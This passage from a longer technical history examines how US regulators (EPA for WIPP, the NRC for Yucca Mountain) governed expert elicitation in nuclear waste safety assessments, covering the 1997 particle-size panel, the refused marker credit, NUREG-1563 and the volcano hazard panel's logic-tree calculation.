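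The Yucca Mountain standard limits the radiation dose, which allowed regulators to drop the probability that someone drills into the repository. EPA (2001) issued the first version of the standard, and the NRC then wrote it into its own rules. The NRC prescribes a scenario in which people looking for water use today's methods to drill a single borehole through a corroded waste package to the aquifer below, and nobody seals it properly afterwards. DOE works out the earliest time at which drillers could go through a package without noticing, calculates the dose from then on, and compares it with the limit, separately from the main calculation.

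### What regulators gain and lose by fixing the assumption

With a fixed scenario, the parties to a hearing don't have to argue about how likely people are to drill into the repository, which no one can know. Suppose the prescribed borehole would give someone a dose of 10 millirem a year. It would add 2 millirem to the mean dose at Washington A's estimate of a 20% chance of drilling, but only 0.1 at Washington B's estimate of 1%, so the parties would have to argue about which team understood the future better. The NRC's rule treats the drilling as certain, so the dose is 10 millirem whichever team is right, and the parties can argue about corrosion and groundwater, where there is evidence. This is the most cautious assumption for a single hole, but it isn't cautious about how many holes people might drill.

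It also removes an applicant's temptation to choose experts for their optimism. Boston's estimate is about 0.04 holes through the waste, roughly a ninetieth of what EPA's 1985 limit implied, and the reduction rests mainly on one team's view of how long people will want oil and gas. There is no sign that Sandia steered the panel. Outside professors chose the members, and Washington A's answer was inconvenient for DOE. But if an applicant did choose a panel for its optimism, a regulator would have no data to show it.

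EPA's assumptions are also open. They are published in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the public could comment on them before EPA adopted them. So the defenders' argument, which compares an open guess with a hidden one, doesn't settle the matter. The disagreement is over whether a panel of experts or an agency accountable for its rules should make the guess.

The agency's guess can be strange because Section 194.33 projects one century's drilling rate over the next 10,000 years. If companies drill heavily in the years before DOE applies, the assumed rate rises for the whole period, even though a boom is almost no evidence of drilling rates in the year 9000. Holding technology constant also excludes most of the unusual possibilities that the panels were good at finding, such as driverless tunnelling machines digging through the site.

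Because the Yucca Mountain scenario always assumes exactly one borehole, it also treats a repository under an oil field the same as one in rock that nobody would ever want to drill. A government choosing between sites or deciding how much to spend on markers needs at least a rough idea of which site people are more likely to disturb. WIPP's regulators can get that from the historical record.

Fixed assumptions are also easy to mistake for forecasts. DOE reports its results for WIPP as probabilities of release over 10,000 years, just as it would if every input to the model were an estimate. But those probabilities hold only if people keep drilling in the Delaware Basin throughout that period as they did in the past century.

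## The EPA rule on expert judgment and the WIPP decision, 1996 to 1998

EPA fixed its assumptions about future society at WIPP by rule, but it let DOE consult experts about physical quantities that nobody could measure, such as the state of the waste after thousands of years underground. Section 194.26 of the 1996 criteria, "Expert judgment", sets the conditions for doing so. These conditions are legally binding on DOE, whereas the NRC staff's advice to DOE about Yucca Mountain that year was only guidance.

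EPA missed the October 1994 deadline that Congress had set for the criteria, and in 1995 the State of New Mexico and a citizens' group, the Southwest Research and Information Center, sued over the delay. According to EPA's *Response to Comments* (1996), the agency asked an outside advisory council about its proposals on markers, release limits and peer review. After the criteria came out, New Mexico went to court again to challenge their content.

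### The conditions for using a panel

Under EPA's rule, DOE may not use expert judgment in place of information that it could reasonably get by collecting data or running experiments. *CARD No. 26 Expert Judgment* (1998), EPA's review of DOE's compliance with the rule, explains that DOE may use expert judgment when limits of time, resources or physical setting keep it from getting the data soon enough. EPA's guidance also asks DOE to explain why it has no data and to estimate how long the experiments would have taken. Without that estimate, an applicant that plans its own research, as DOE does, could put off an experiment for years and then cite lack of time as a reason for using experts.

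DOE must name each expert and the expert's employer, which rules out the anonymity that experts had in NUREG-1150. It must also submit the questions, the background papers, the records of interviews and discussions, and the reasoning behind the answers. EPA wants the opinions of every expert, whether or not DOE uses them. Otherwise DOE could leave out of its application a panel whose results it disliked, or drop an expert who expected large releases.

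The panel cannot include anyone on the team that asks the question or will use the answer, or anyone who supervises the users or works under them. The experts' knowledge has to suit the question, both individually and as a group. A panel needs at least five members, unless DOE documents a shortage of experts. At least two-thirds of them (four on a panel of five) must come from outside DOE and its contractors. If DOE shows that there are too few qualified outsiders, one-third is enough (two on a panel of five). A professor whose research depends on DOE grants still counts as an outsider, so EPA's guidance asks for each expert's history of grants and payments from DOE.

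DOE must also tell the panel how it will use their judgment, and then use it that way. An expert who thinks a number is for rough planning may take less care over its extreme values than one who knows that a certification depends on it.

Finally, the public must have a reasonable opportunity to present scientific and technical views to the panel. This matters more at WIPP than it would at Yucca Mountain, because at WIPP no licensing board questions the experts as witnesses. EPA publishes a proposal, takes written comments, holds public hearings and then issues a final rule. Outsiders who want to influence the experts therefore have to do it while the panel is at work.

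Section 194.26 doesn't tell DOE how to combine the experts' answers, and it doesn't require seed questions. A panel could meet every condition and still be badly overconfident. Under the conditions, EPA and the public can find out who said what and why, but they have to judge for themselves whether the answers are good.

### The 149 parameters

DOE filed its application on 29 October 1996 and reported no elicitations. EPA's reviewers then found that DOE had attributed 149 parameters (the numbers and ranges that go into the performance assessment) to "professional judgment" without adequate explanation. EPA's criteria have no category for professional judgment. According to DOE, they require each parameter to come from data, experiments or an elicitation. A strict reading of the criteria could have forced DOE to hold a very large number of elicitations.

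EPA wrote to DOE three times between 19 March and 25 April 1997 to ask where the parameter values had come from. DOE improved its records at Sandia, and EPA decided that they now showed a proper derivation for all but one of the 149 parameters. The decision was partly justified because the 149 included physical constants and settings that control how the computer code runs. A physical constant needs only a reference to its source, and a panel of five experts would add nothing. But EPA's review doesn't show how many of the 148 accepted parameters were estimates of something uncertain. Any such estimates received much less scrutiny than a panel's answer would have.

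Members of the public objected to DOE's statement that it had used no expert judgment, and to the role of professional judgment in the inputs. EPA replied that "expert judgment" in its criteria meant "a formal, highly structured elicitation of expert opinion", and that DOE had therefore used the term correctly.

Under that definition, an analyst who settles on a value alone needs only a traceable record, while one who asks five outside experts must meet every condition in section 194.26, including public notice. This gives applicants a reason to avoid panels and keep judgments informal, which Hora and colleagues had warned against. EPA could counter this only by checking the records and ordering an elicitation where they fell short, as it did for the remaining parameter.

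### The particle-size panel

That parameter was the size of the waste particles when someone drills into them. In the sealed rooms, corroding steel and rotting organic waste give off gas. If a drill breaks in while the gas is under pressure, the escaping gas can push loose waste into the borehole, a release EPA calls spallings. Fine grains move more easily than lumps, so particle size affects how much waste comes out. EPA concluded that neither existing data nor new experiments could determine this size.

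DOE's application had used particle sizes from 40 micrometres, about half the width of a human hair, to 20 centimetres. EPA found too little support for this range and, in its letter of 25 April, ordered DOE to hold an elicitation. The panel met in Carlsbad from 5 to 9 May 1997. Four of its six members came from consulting firms and two had university ties. Two of the six were DOE contractors, the most that EPA's two-thirds rule allows on a panel of that size. An outside facilitator led the discussion, and a court reporter recorded it. The experts heard presentations by Sandia and by the Environmental Evaluation Group, a team of scientists who reviewed WIPP for New Mexico.

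DOE had started publicising the panel on 18 April and sent about 2,900 announcements to government agencies, newspapers, radio stations and public interest groups. It reserved afternoon and evening slots for the public and published a draft report on 12 May, three days after the panel finished. The experts incorporated the Environmental Evaluation Group's comments into the final report of 3 June and set aside all other public comments as outside their scope. EPA watched the sessions, audited the paperwork and found nothing to correct, and it recommended only that DOE acknowledge each public comment with a postcard.

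*Estimate WIPP Waste Particle Sizes Based on Expert Elicitation Results* (Wang, 1997), a memo by a Sandia scientist, describes the panel's model for working out particle sizes from what happens in the repository. The experts sorted the waste into metals, organic material, rubber and plastics, and a mixed group that included soil, glass and cement. They also included the salt that falls from the roof and the magnesium oxide that DOE packs around the drums. For each material they estimated the starting sizes and then how crushing, corrosion and decay would change them.

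Cementation was the most important process. When steel corrodes and magnesium oxide takes up water, most of the products harden between the waste particles and bind them together. The panel expected at most a quarter of the products to stay loose, as grains averaging two micrometres across. It expected the waste to become a single mass the size of the room once cement filled about 40% of the pores.

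Sandia could not use this model as it stood. The performance assessment didn't calculate all the chemical reactions that the model needed as inputs. The panel had described cementation only for waste with about 25% pore space, but Sandia expected 45 to 50%, and the spreadsheet accompanying the panel's report handled cementation differently from the report. The panel's figures for salt were also inconsistent. The average volume it gave corresponds to a grain 2.7 centimetres across, but the average volume implied by its formula corresponds to a grain about five micrometres across. Wang used the formula as the more cautious choice.

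The panel had also counted particles, but a release depends on their volume. Wang gives the example of ten particles one centimetre across mixed with 1,000 particles one millimetre across. The small ones make up 99% of the number but only about 9% of the volume, so a borehole that hit the mixture would bring up mostly material from the large ones.

Wang therefore set the spreadsheet aside and recalculated the sizes from the panel's data. To fill the gap on cementation, Wang assumed that the 40% figure holds at any porosity up to 50%, by analogy with the way loose sand hardens into sandstone. If *d*₀ is a grain's original diameter in metres and *c* is the share of the pores that cement has filled, the new diameter *d* is given by

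log *d* = log 2 − ((0.4 − *c*) / 0.4) × (log 2 − log *d*₀), for *c* up to 0.4.

At *c* = 0, the grain keeps its original size. At *c* = 0.2, with cement in a fifth of the pores, a two-micrometre grain is part of a two-millimetre lump, and at *c* = 0.4 it is part of a block two metres across. This line is cautious because it predicts less clumping than the curve the panel sketched.

For the lower limit, Wang assumed a case meant to be worse than anything likely to happen. In it, 40% of the steel and the magnesium oxide has reacted, all the organic material, rubber and plastic has decayed, and none of the loose grains have stuck together. The geometric mean of the particle sizes is then 1.3 millimetres and the median 1.5 millimetres, but the arithmetic mean is 13 centimetres because a few large pieces raise it. The arithmetic mean is usually the cautious average for accident frequencies, but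 here it would have been the least cautious, since large pieces are harder to release. Wang chose one millimetre as the smallest plausible average size. The largest was ten centimetres, because pieces wider than the drill bit can't come up the hole.

So the range used in the performance assessment came partly from the panel and partly from one analyst's assumptions. Wang discussed the work with EPA and reports that one of the six experts, Mike Gross, agreed with its criticisms of the model. Section 194.26 doesn't require DOE to take a reworked answer back to the panel. The changes look sound, and Gross confirmed that the panel had counted particles for convenience and never meant the counts to be inputs to the computer codes. But the assumption about cementation at higher porosity was the kind of judgment that EPA had wanted from experts, and DOE could have put the question to all six in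 a second short meeting.

### What the panel changed

EPA required a rerun of DOE's calculations with altered inputs, called the Performance Assessment Verification Test. For spallings, the rerun took the volume of released waste from a range instead of calculating it from particle size. The panel's answer therefore did not affect the rerun's results for spallings, the type of release that had led EPA to order the elicitation.

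DOE used the new sizes to estimate how well the waste resists erosion by drilling fluid. That resistance determines the amount of cavings, the waste that circulating fluid washes off the borehole walls. EPA accepted this use as consistent with the purpose the panel had been told, because the elicitation plan included a supplementary statement on how DOE would use the result.

The panel's results also let EPA check DOE's original range. The new lower limit of one millimetre is 25 times DOE's 40 micrometres. As Wang points out, DOE had already allowed for finer waste, and so for larger releases, than the elicitation supported. DOE's range had lacked a documented basis, but its lower end, which matters for safety, was not too optimistic. The comparison is inexact because Wang's limits apply to the average grain size in the waste, and individual grains can be much smaller.

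### Seven hundred years of credit

EPA applied section 194.26 more strictly to markers and records. Under another section of the criteria, DOE could assume that these would reduce, but not eliminate, accidental drilling for up to 700 years. DOE also had to show that the markers and records would "endure and be understood" by potential intruders throughout the period for which it claimed this reduction.

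New Mexico, supported by Texas, challenged this provision and others as too vague. The state's lawyers argued that "endure and be understood" set no standard at all. In *State of N.M. v. E.P.A.* (1997), decided three days after DOE's final report on particle size, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found the phrase "rather lucid" compared with familiar legal tests such as the "reasonable man".

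New Mexico also argued that nobody could predict whether markers would work, so EPA should not let DOE try for credit. The judges thought this weakened the state's complaint that the rule was vague. Such a complaint is more convincing if the petitioner can show that a more precise rule is feasible, and New Mexico was insisting that precision was impossible. Given the uncertainty, the judges thought it sensible to make DOE justify any credit it wanted. They added that the state could raise the impossibility argument again when EPA decided whether to certify the site.

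*New Mexico v. EPA* (1997), a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, shows that the state had also suspected outside influence. EPA had talked to DOE and the White House budget office after the comment period closed, but the court held that these talks had not caused the changes to the marker provisions. It upheld the criteria in full. The judges decided only that EPA had acted reasonably in leaving open whether experts can estimate how well a marker works.

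By then DOE had asked for the full 700 years. At a constant drilling rate, that would have removed 7% of the expected boreholes, the ones that would have hit the waste when it was most radioactive. Americium-241, an important source of the waste's early radioactivity, loses about two-thirds of its radioactivity over 700 years.

EPA refused the credit, partly because the Department of Energy (DOE) had not held an elicitation. By DOE's account, it had written its own proposal for the credit and sent it to a three-person peer review panel. EPA did not accept peer review as equivalent to an elicitation, and it pointed out that its criteria require at least five experts. DOE's two earlier panels, on future societies and on markers, could not make up for the missing elicitation because neither had seen the design in DOE's application or worked out a credit based on it, and DOE had not asked EPA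 to count their results.

The strongest reason for the refusal is that DOE's own staff had produced the estimate, and the reviewers had only judged whether it was acceptable. Having five reviewers instead of three would not have fixed this. New Mexico had lost its case in court, but the refusal gave it the result it wanted, at least for this application. EPA did not need to decide whether the effectiveness of markers can be predicted, and DOE could still return with a proper panel.

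EPA certified WIPP in May 1998 without the credit, so it considered the site safe enough even if markers did nothing. EPA's final decision, *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1998), still made certification conditional on DOE showing that it could feasibly build the markers and place the records in archives. DOE also had to submit a revised schedule for doing both as soon as possible after closing the repository.

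### No second elicitation

DOE's 2014 application reports no formal elicitation at WIPP since the original certification, and EPA's 2022 notice of the fourth recertification records none for the period after that application. The 1997 panel on particle size is therefore the only elicitation on record under section 194.26 through that recertification.

DOE did not convene experts under the 1996 conditions even as WIPP changed. In February 2014 a radiological release contaminated the southern end of the repository, and DOE stopped bringing in waste for nearly three years. It later abandoned one block of waste rooms as unsafe. It also updated its drilling rates and its estimates of how easily the waste's radioactive elements dissolve.

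EPA has also dealt with uncertain inputs through sensitivity studies, in which analysts change an input and see how far the estimated releases move. It ran six for the 2022 decision, varying, among other things, how quickly empty rooms close up, how often drillers plug their boreholes, and how readily radioactive elements dissolve. If releases stay within the limits for every plausible value, the regulator doesn't need to know how likely each value is. But someone must be able to say which values are plausible, and if releases exceed the limits for some of them, the regulator still needs probabilities.

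Any future elicitation for a recertification would also be subject to less outside control than the 1997 panel was. Congress exempted recertifications, which take place every five years, from formal rulemaking and judicial review. The public could still address the panel and comment on DOE's application, but nobody could go to court to challenge EPA's acceptance of the experts' answer.

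## The NRC guidance of 1996 and its critics

In December 1988 DOE published its plan for investigating Yucca Mountain. The following August the NRC staff objected that the plan relied too heavily on expert elicitation as a substitute for data and quantitative analysis. Kotra and colleagues describe two later disputes of this kind. In the Calico Hills Risk/Benefit Analysis, DOE used experts to compare ways of exploring a layer of rock beneath the planned repository. In the Early Site Suitability Evaluation of 1992, a DOE contractor assessed whether the site still looked suitable. The staff criticized how both elicitations were run and how DOE used the results to decide what to investigate.

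The staff worried most that DOE would use elicitation to avoid collecting data, and by the mid-1990s DOE had more reason to do so. It was restructuring the programme, and the staff expected it to gather less data and rely more on bounding analyses, which are calculations that use deliberately pessimistic values. Tom Bjerstedt of DOE said at a meeting of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent federal body that reviews DOE's work on nuclear waste, that the programme had entered "an era of limitations" (*Winter Board Meeting* transcript, 1996).

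The NRC staff published their guidance, NUREG-1563, in November 1996.

### When to consider a panel

The guidance gives four conditions under which DOE should consider an elicitation on a matter important to its safety case. Any one of them is enough:

- DOE cannot reasonably obtain the data, or the analysis is impractical. Extensive drilling could damage the site's ability to hold waste, for example, and no experiment can run for thousands of years.
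- The uncertainties are large and could affect whether the repository meets the standard.
- More than one model fits the data, and choosing between them could change the calculated result considerably.
- Someone has to judge whether a bounding assumption is pessimistic enough, especially if DOE wants to use it as a reason to stop collecting data.

Even then, DOE may use informal judgment instead of a panel, as long as it documents its reasoning. But it may not use an elicitation in place of data it could reasonably collect. EPA has the same rule for WIPP, where it is binding.

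### The nine steps

| Step | What DOE should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objective | Decide how it will use the result | This determines which experts and what kind of answer it needs |
| 2. Selection | Choose experts by written criteria, with varied training and approaches | Experts with similar backgrounds tend to share assumptions |
| 3. Refinement | Split the question into simpler parts with the experts' help | Experts judge the parts more easily, and reviewers can compare them |
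| 4. Information | Give every expert the same material, covering the full range of views | One-sided material could steer the answers |
| 5. Training | Have the experts practise stating beliefs as probabilities, and warn them about biases | Most specialists have little experience of this |
| 6. Elicitation | Question each expert or team in private, in the same way, and record the reasons | Reviewers need to see how each expert reached an answer |
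| 7. Feedback | Show experts their results and record the reasons for any change | Experts can correct mistakes |
| 8. Aggregation | Explain how it combined the answers, if it did, and keep the individual ones | Reviewers can trace each expert's effect on the result |
| 9. Documentation | Separate the experts' own answers from later processing | Outsiders can reconstruct the work |

The experts have to agree to be publicly identified with their judgments. DOE also has to keep each expert's answer and reasoning, because the staff would generally not accept a consensus or a spokesman's summary without them. Two panels could each report an annual frequency of one in 100 million, even though all five members of one panel gave roughly that figure and answers on the other ranged from one in a million to one in 10 billion. A licensing board would have good reason to treat the two results differently.

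Experts must also declare possible conflicts of interest in writing. A conflict does not disqualify them, because the field is small and most known specialists have probably worked for one of the parties. DOE should balance the panel and tell every member about the conflicts. It may even appoint its own staff and contractors, and the guidance does not limit them to one-third of the panel, as EPA does.

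*The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992), a report for the NRC, describes a stricter arrangement from NUREG-1150. An employee of a pump manufacturer knew things about the pump's behaviour under severe stress that the panel did not. The organisers had the employee testify to the panel, and the members decided how much to believe. DOE could have had its own scientists testify in the same way, so that the panel could use their knowledge without including them as members.

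Experts with no financial interest can still be biased. Kotra and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to discard information that conflicts with their experience, so they want the normative expert to confront each specialist with contrary evidence. Winkler and colleagues recommend asking about the extremes of a distribution before the middle, because people who start from a central value tend to stay too close to it and give ranges that are too narrow.

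If experts still disagree widely after commenting on each other's views, DOE should report each significantly different view separately. It can then run the performance assessment with each view, or use them as the extremes in a sensitivity study. In the earlier five-expert example, a board would see the results for one in a million and one in 1,000 as well as for the mean of one in 5,000.

Kotra and colleagues expected that equal weights would often suit a panel that had followed these steps, but they did not require equal weights or ask for seed questions.

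### What the procedure is worth at a hearing

The guidance is not a regulation, and DOE may use other methods. Kotra and colleagues warn that following every step "in no way guarantees" that the result will meet DOE's burden of proof. A visibly flawed or badly documented elicitation, however, weakens DOE's case. This position is sensible because a good procedure can show that an answer fairly represents what the experts believe, but not that they know enough to answer. A licensing board decides how much weight the answer deserves.

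The Review Board asked the staff when they might reject an elicitation that had followed the guidance. The staff gave the example of later analyses or opinions that contradicted the elicitation. The guidance tells DOE to re-examine an elicitation if new data could change the experts' answers. DOE objected that this might never end if data kept coming in, and the staff reworded the passage to call for updates "as appropriate".

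The NRC's Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste warned that if some of the experts could not testify, one witness might have to present the whole elicitation and might be unable to defend the other experts' reasoning as his or her own. The committee suggested that the Commission look at how its hearings handle such evidence. The staff replied that this was beyond the scope of the guidance.

### Five climatologists and 10,000 years

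The staff had already tried the procedure in 1992 and 1993, when their contractor ran a climate elicitation so that they could learn how the method worked before reviewing DOE's. *The use of probability elicitation in the high-level nuclear waste regulation program* (Dewispelare, Herren and Clemen, 1995) reports that the panel's five climatologists helped choose the climate variables. An interviewer then asked each of them separately to estimate every variable at seven future dates.

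The interviews used the fractile technique, in which experts give values such as the 5%, 50% and 95% points used in Cooke's method. Joining these points gives a cumulative probability distribution.

In *Future climate at Yucca Mountain, Nevada proposed high-level radioactive waste repository*, Miklas, Norwine and colleagues (1995) report that the panel described the future climate as very stable. The experts expected the Sierra Nevada, which keeps rain from reaching the site, to remain the main influence on the climate there for the next 10,000 years. They also expected human-caused warming to matter within the first 3,000 years, and cooling from changes in the Earth's orbit to matter after about 5,000.

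The mountains will hardly change in 10,000 years, which supports the panel's view. But Sharpe (2003), in *Yucca Mountain Climate*, attributes the site's present dry climate to global air circulation as well as regional and local landforms, and circulation can change. Kotra and colleagues note that the area's climate ranged from wet to arid during the Quaternary, roughly the last 2.6 million years.

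Even in a fairly stable climate, the amount of water reaching the waste may not be stable. Suppose 150 millimetres of rain fall in a year and all but 5 evaporate or run off. If another 10 millimetres fell and the losses stayed the same, three times as much water would soak into the mountain. A performance assessment therefore needs the panel's distributions, because the words "very stable" could cover a difference that matters.

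The organisers had most difficulty at the end, when they brought the climatologists together to agree on combined distributions. The climatologists' answers varied too much, and they held to them too firmly. The organisers then combined the answers mathematically, which was quicker and easier to document. Procedures like SSHAC's rely on discussion to bring a panel to a shared result. The trial did not use SSHAC's method, so it shows only that discussion may not produce agreement.

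The other lessons were more encouraging. All the climatologists thought the training was essential and said the site visit made their interpretations more realistic. The organisers found that peer nomination worked even on a short schedule. These are judgments by the people who took part, and nobody can yet check the forecasts.

The trial was also easier than a real case because the NRC had no repository to defend, whereas DOE would be using experts to support its own application. DOE might have learned from the trial, but Bjerstedt told the Review Board that DOE had neither taken part nor observed, and that he had found no record of an invitation.

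### Nevada's objection: who decides that data are out of reach?

Nevada commented on the draft guidance in May 1996, four months after Steve Frishman presented the state's views to the Review Board. The state found the draft generally responsive to its concerns, but objected to the prominence it gave to cost and practicality. Nevada wrote that DOE's priorities often changed from year to year with the budget. Research that seemed necessary one year could be dropped as impractical the next, and DOE would then treat the question as closed.

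The state gave the example of the steep slope in the water table north of Yucca Mountain. DOE had considered it important to understand the cause when it had more money for surface-based tests, but now seemed to have decided, by informal judgment, that the cause didn't matter. A panel could give such a decision more authority without adding any knowledge about the slope.

Nevada also pointed out, in the strongest part of its objection, that the last three conditions for an elicitation often follow from the first. Uncertainty may be large, or two models may fit the data, because DOE has decided not to collect the data that would settle the matter.

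The staff replied that DOE was responsible for choosing how to demonstrate safety, and that the guidance already ruled out elicitation where data were reasonably obtainable. They added a phrase about the NRC's "paramount responsibility to protect public health and safety" but kept the four conditions. They also refused Nevada's request for more explicit guidance on recording why DOE had chosen to use a panel. They thought the text already covered this by telling DOE to document why it had used judgments instead of obtaining objective information.

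The Review Board also asked which questions were so critical that DOE should answer them almost entirely with data, and when data became too expensive to collect. The staff declined to address either matter in the guidance. They argued that which questions were critical would depend on how DOE built its case, for example on whether it claimed any benefit from the metal cladding around spent fuel.

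That division of responsibility is reasonable, since the applicant designs the repository and the regulator judges it. But it meant that the NRC might not rule on a missing experiment until it reviewed a finished application, after DOE had spent years and a great deal of money on the site. The staff's handling of their own 1989 complaint suggests how hard it was to insist on data earlier. They had asked DOE to update its plan to ensure that the necessary data would be available. DOE never did, and by 1996 the staff were considering withdrawing the request because the programme had changed so much.

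The NRC staff were willing to close the rest of the complaint if DOE revised its 1995 guidelines on expert judgment. The staff found that the guidelines confused expert judgment, elicitation and peer review, gave no procedure for running an elicitation, and did not explain how to deal with conflicts of interest.

### In-house experts

The Review Board and the National Academy of Sciences had criticised DOE's plans for using experts, particularly its handling of bias and conflicts of interest. Critics also complained that DOE relied almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors. At the January 1996 meeting Jared Cohon, who chaired the session, repeated the Board's view that DOE needed outside experts.

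DOE accepted part of this. Bjerstedt said that DOE would seek qualified outsiders and would not allow anonymous panel members. But he said it would not exclude people merely because it had paid them for unrelated work, and it would not pick members to represent interest groups.

The Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste wanted state agencies and public interest groups to help nominate experts, and the staff added these groups to the guidance as possible sources of names. Outside nominations are a weak safeguard if the applicant controls the final choice. Winkler and colleagues recommend that an independent outside panel evaluate the nominees, much as three professors had done for the WIPP futures study. Under the NRC guidance, the normative experts and generalists choose the panel, and the generalists may come from the project's own staff. They are supposed to be impartial and to document their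 choices, so a reviewer could notice a lopsided panel, but it would be harder to notice one chosen from qualified people who were all slightly optimistic.

### Value judgments presented as science

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette made a broader criticism in a 1993 book on the Yucca Mountain studies. She argued that risk assessors make value judgments throughout their work and present the results as science. For example, they judge that a simplified model is accurate enough, that a few samples can represent a mountain, or that a given risk is acceptable. She also objected to treating ignorance as evidence of safety, as in the argument that a site is suitable because nobody has shown that it is unsuitable. She concluded that society should not bury the waste permanently yet, but store it where later generations can monitor and retrieve it.

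This is not a case against all expert judgment, since science cannot do without it. A main complaint about the Yucca Mountain studies was that they often gave no limits of error for the judgments they relied on. Kotra and colleagues do not discuss Shrader-Frechette's work, but their procedure partly answers that complaint. Each expert has to state a range and give reasons for it, and DOE has to preserve disagreements among the experts. An expert can also express ignorance with a very wide distribution, instead of having to call the site suitable or unsuitable.

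A wide distribution is still a judgment, though, and elicitation does not settle what risk is acceptable. At Yucca Mountain, EPA decides that through a public process when it sets the dose limit, so the experts need only answer questions about the site.

The fourth condition blurs this division. Whether an assumption is "appropriately conservative" depends partly on rock and water and partly on how much margin for error the public should have. Geologists have no special authority on the margin. DOE could avoid the problem by asking them only for the probability that the true value is worse than the assumed one, and leaving the NRC to decide whether that probability is low enough.

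### After 1996

Because the NRC had no general guidance on elicitation, the staff wrote the 1996 guidance only for high-level waste and said they might later write guidance for other areas. The NRC's rules for Yucca Mountain require DOE to explain in its application how it used expert elicitation, and the agency's 2003 review plan directs reviewers to the 1996 guidance.

The larger change came in guidance on earthquake studies. In 2012 the NRC changed the goal of a SSHAC study from representing the views of the informed technical community to representing the range of "technically defensible interpretations" of the data. A panel now has to judge how well the evidence supports a minority view, rather than estimate how many specialists hold it. This helps a lone dissenter with good evidence, but the panel members still decide which interpretations are defensible.

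## The volcano panel at Yucca Mountain, 1995 to 1996

DOE held its elicitation on volcanoes while the NRC staff were still drafting their guidance. Small basalt volcanoes have erupted around Yucca Mountain over the past five million years, several of them in Crater Flat, the basin just to the west. The magma that feeds them rises through the rock in thin, nearly vertical sheets called dikes. A dike under the mountain could cut through the tunnels holding the waste. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes how DOE had ten earth scientists estimate how often this would happen.

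DOE asked the experts only for the annual frequency, over the next 10,000 years, with which magma would intersect the repository, whether or not it then reached the surface. They did not have to estimate how many waste packages the magma would damage or how much radioactive material would escape.

The panel supplemented existing fieldwork. Los Alamos National Laboratory had studied the area's volcanoes for DOE since 1979, and geologists from several institutions had mapped, dated and chemically analysed the cones. But estimating the frequency of volcanic events from a map of old volcanoes requires deciding which ones to count, over what period and over how large an area. Published calculations differed in these choices, and nobody had weighted and combined the alternatives.

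### Choosing the ten

Geomatrix Consultants, a San Francisco firm, ran the study with a ten-member team. Three members had served on the SSHAC committee, whose procedure the study largely followed, and two worked for DOE. The team asked 22 earth scientists for nominations to the panel and received more than 70 names. It invited 17 people, telling them to expect about 25 days of work, and ten accepted.

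Four of the seven who declined had travel plans or other commitments, and the other three cited potential conflicts of interest. Those three included people from the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses (the NRC's contractor) and the University of Nevada. Researchers at both places had published their own models of the volcanic hazard.

Bruce Crowe of Los Alamos joined the panel. According to the biographies in Coppersmith and Perman, he had started the volcanic hazard studies at Yucca Mountain, directed DOE's volcanism project until 1994, and still led the laboratory's hazard calculations. The NRC guidance allows an applicant to appoint its own contractors, but the result was lopsided because scientists connected with the regulator withdrew over possible conflicts of interest while the applicant's leading specialist stayed.

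Leaving out Crowe's answer would raise the combined mean by only about 3%. Most of the other nine experts had no significant experience with the Yucca Mountain data. They came from universities, the US Geological Survey and private consulting, and learned about the area partly from reports that Crowe had helped to write.

### Workshops, field trips and interviews

The study took about 18 months. At the first workshop, the experts listed the data they needed, and then they spent a day looking at the cones in Crater Flat. At the second, researchers including scientists from the NRC's contractor and the University of Nevada presented competing models. The panel asked for another field trip and spent two days at Lathrop Wells and Sleeping Butte, where there are more young cones. At the third workshop, the experts received training in stating probabilities and had a last chance to hear rival interpretations.

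The team rehearsed the interview on one of its own members. It then interviewed each expert separately for two days, taking notes so that the expert could concentrate on the reasoning. The experts corrected and expanded the notes through several drafts and signed the final summaries, which appear in the report under their names.

The experts met a fourth time before they finished. They read each other's draft summaries and defended their own choices, and the team showed them the frequencies implied by each expert's answers and by the whole panel's. This let the experts catch mistakes and concentrate on the assumptions that mattered most. Because the screening threshold was public, each expert could also see whether his answer was above or below it. Comparing each expert's answers from before and after the meeting would be the obvious way to check whether the feedback steered them.

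SSHAC wanted independent reviewers to watch a study as it ran, but the three reviewers at Yucca Mountain belonged to the study team. They met the organisers after each workshop day to plan the next, and one had been the subject of the rehearsal interview. Observers from the NRC, Nevada, the affected counties and Native American groups could attend, but they had very little influence on the process because each had only three minutes a day for statements or questions.

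### From counted eruptions to a frequency

The simplest version of the calculation assumes that eruptions happen at a constant rate and are equally likely anywhere in a region. The annual frequency of a hit is then

*frequency* = (*N* / (*T* × *A*)) × *a*,

where *N* is the number of past eruptions in the region, *T* is the number of years in which they happened, *A* is the region's area, and *a* is the repository's effective area. The effective area is larger than the repository itself because an eruption centred a short distance outside could still reach in. For a circular repository of radius *r*, and eruptions that reach a distance *d*, it is π(*r* + *d*)².

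Each input involves a judgment. A logic tree, a branching diagram with a weight on each branch, keeps track of the alternatives. In Coppersmith and Perman's illustrative tree, the analyst gives a weight of 0.8 to counting eruptions over the past 3.2 million years and 0.2 to counting over 10 million. A region of 10,000 square kilometres gets 0.6 and one of 5,000 gets 0.4. Some of the larger volcanic centres could record one eruption or several, so each combination has two possible counts, with equal weights. With a single effective area of 10 square kilometres, the tree gives eight results.

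| Period (million years) | Region (square km) | Eruptions | Weight | Frequency (per billion years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 10,000 | 13 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 3.2 | 10,000 | 12 | 0.24 | 3.8 |
| 3.2 | 5,000 | 11 | 0.16 | 6.9 |
| 3.2 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 15 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 16 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 12 | 0.04 | 2.4 |

In the top row, 13 eruptions in 3.2 million years is about 4.1 per million years. The repository covers 10 square kilometres, a thousandth of the region, so the annual frequency of a hit should be about 4.1 in a billion. (Coppersmith and Perman list 4.0.) The row's weight is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. Multiplying each frequency by its weight and adding the products gives a mean of 4.4 in a billion per year.

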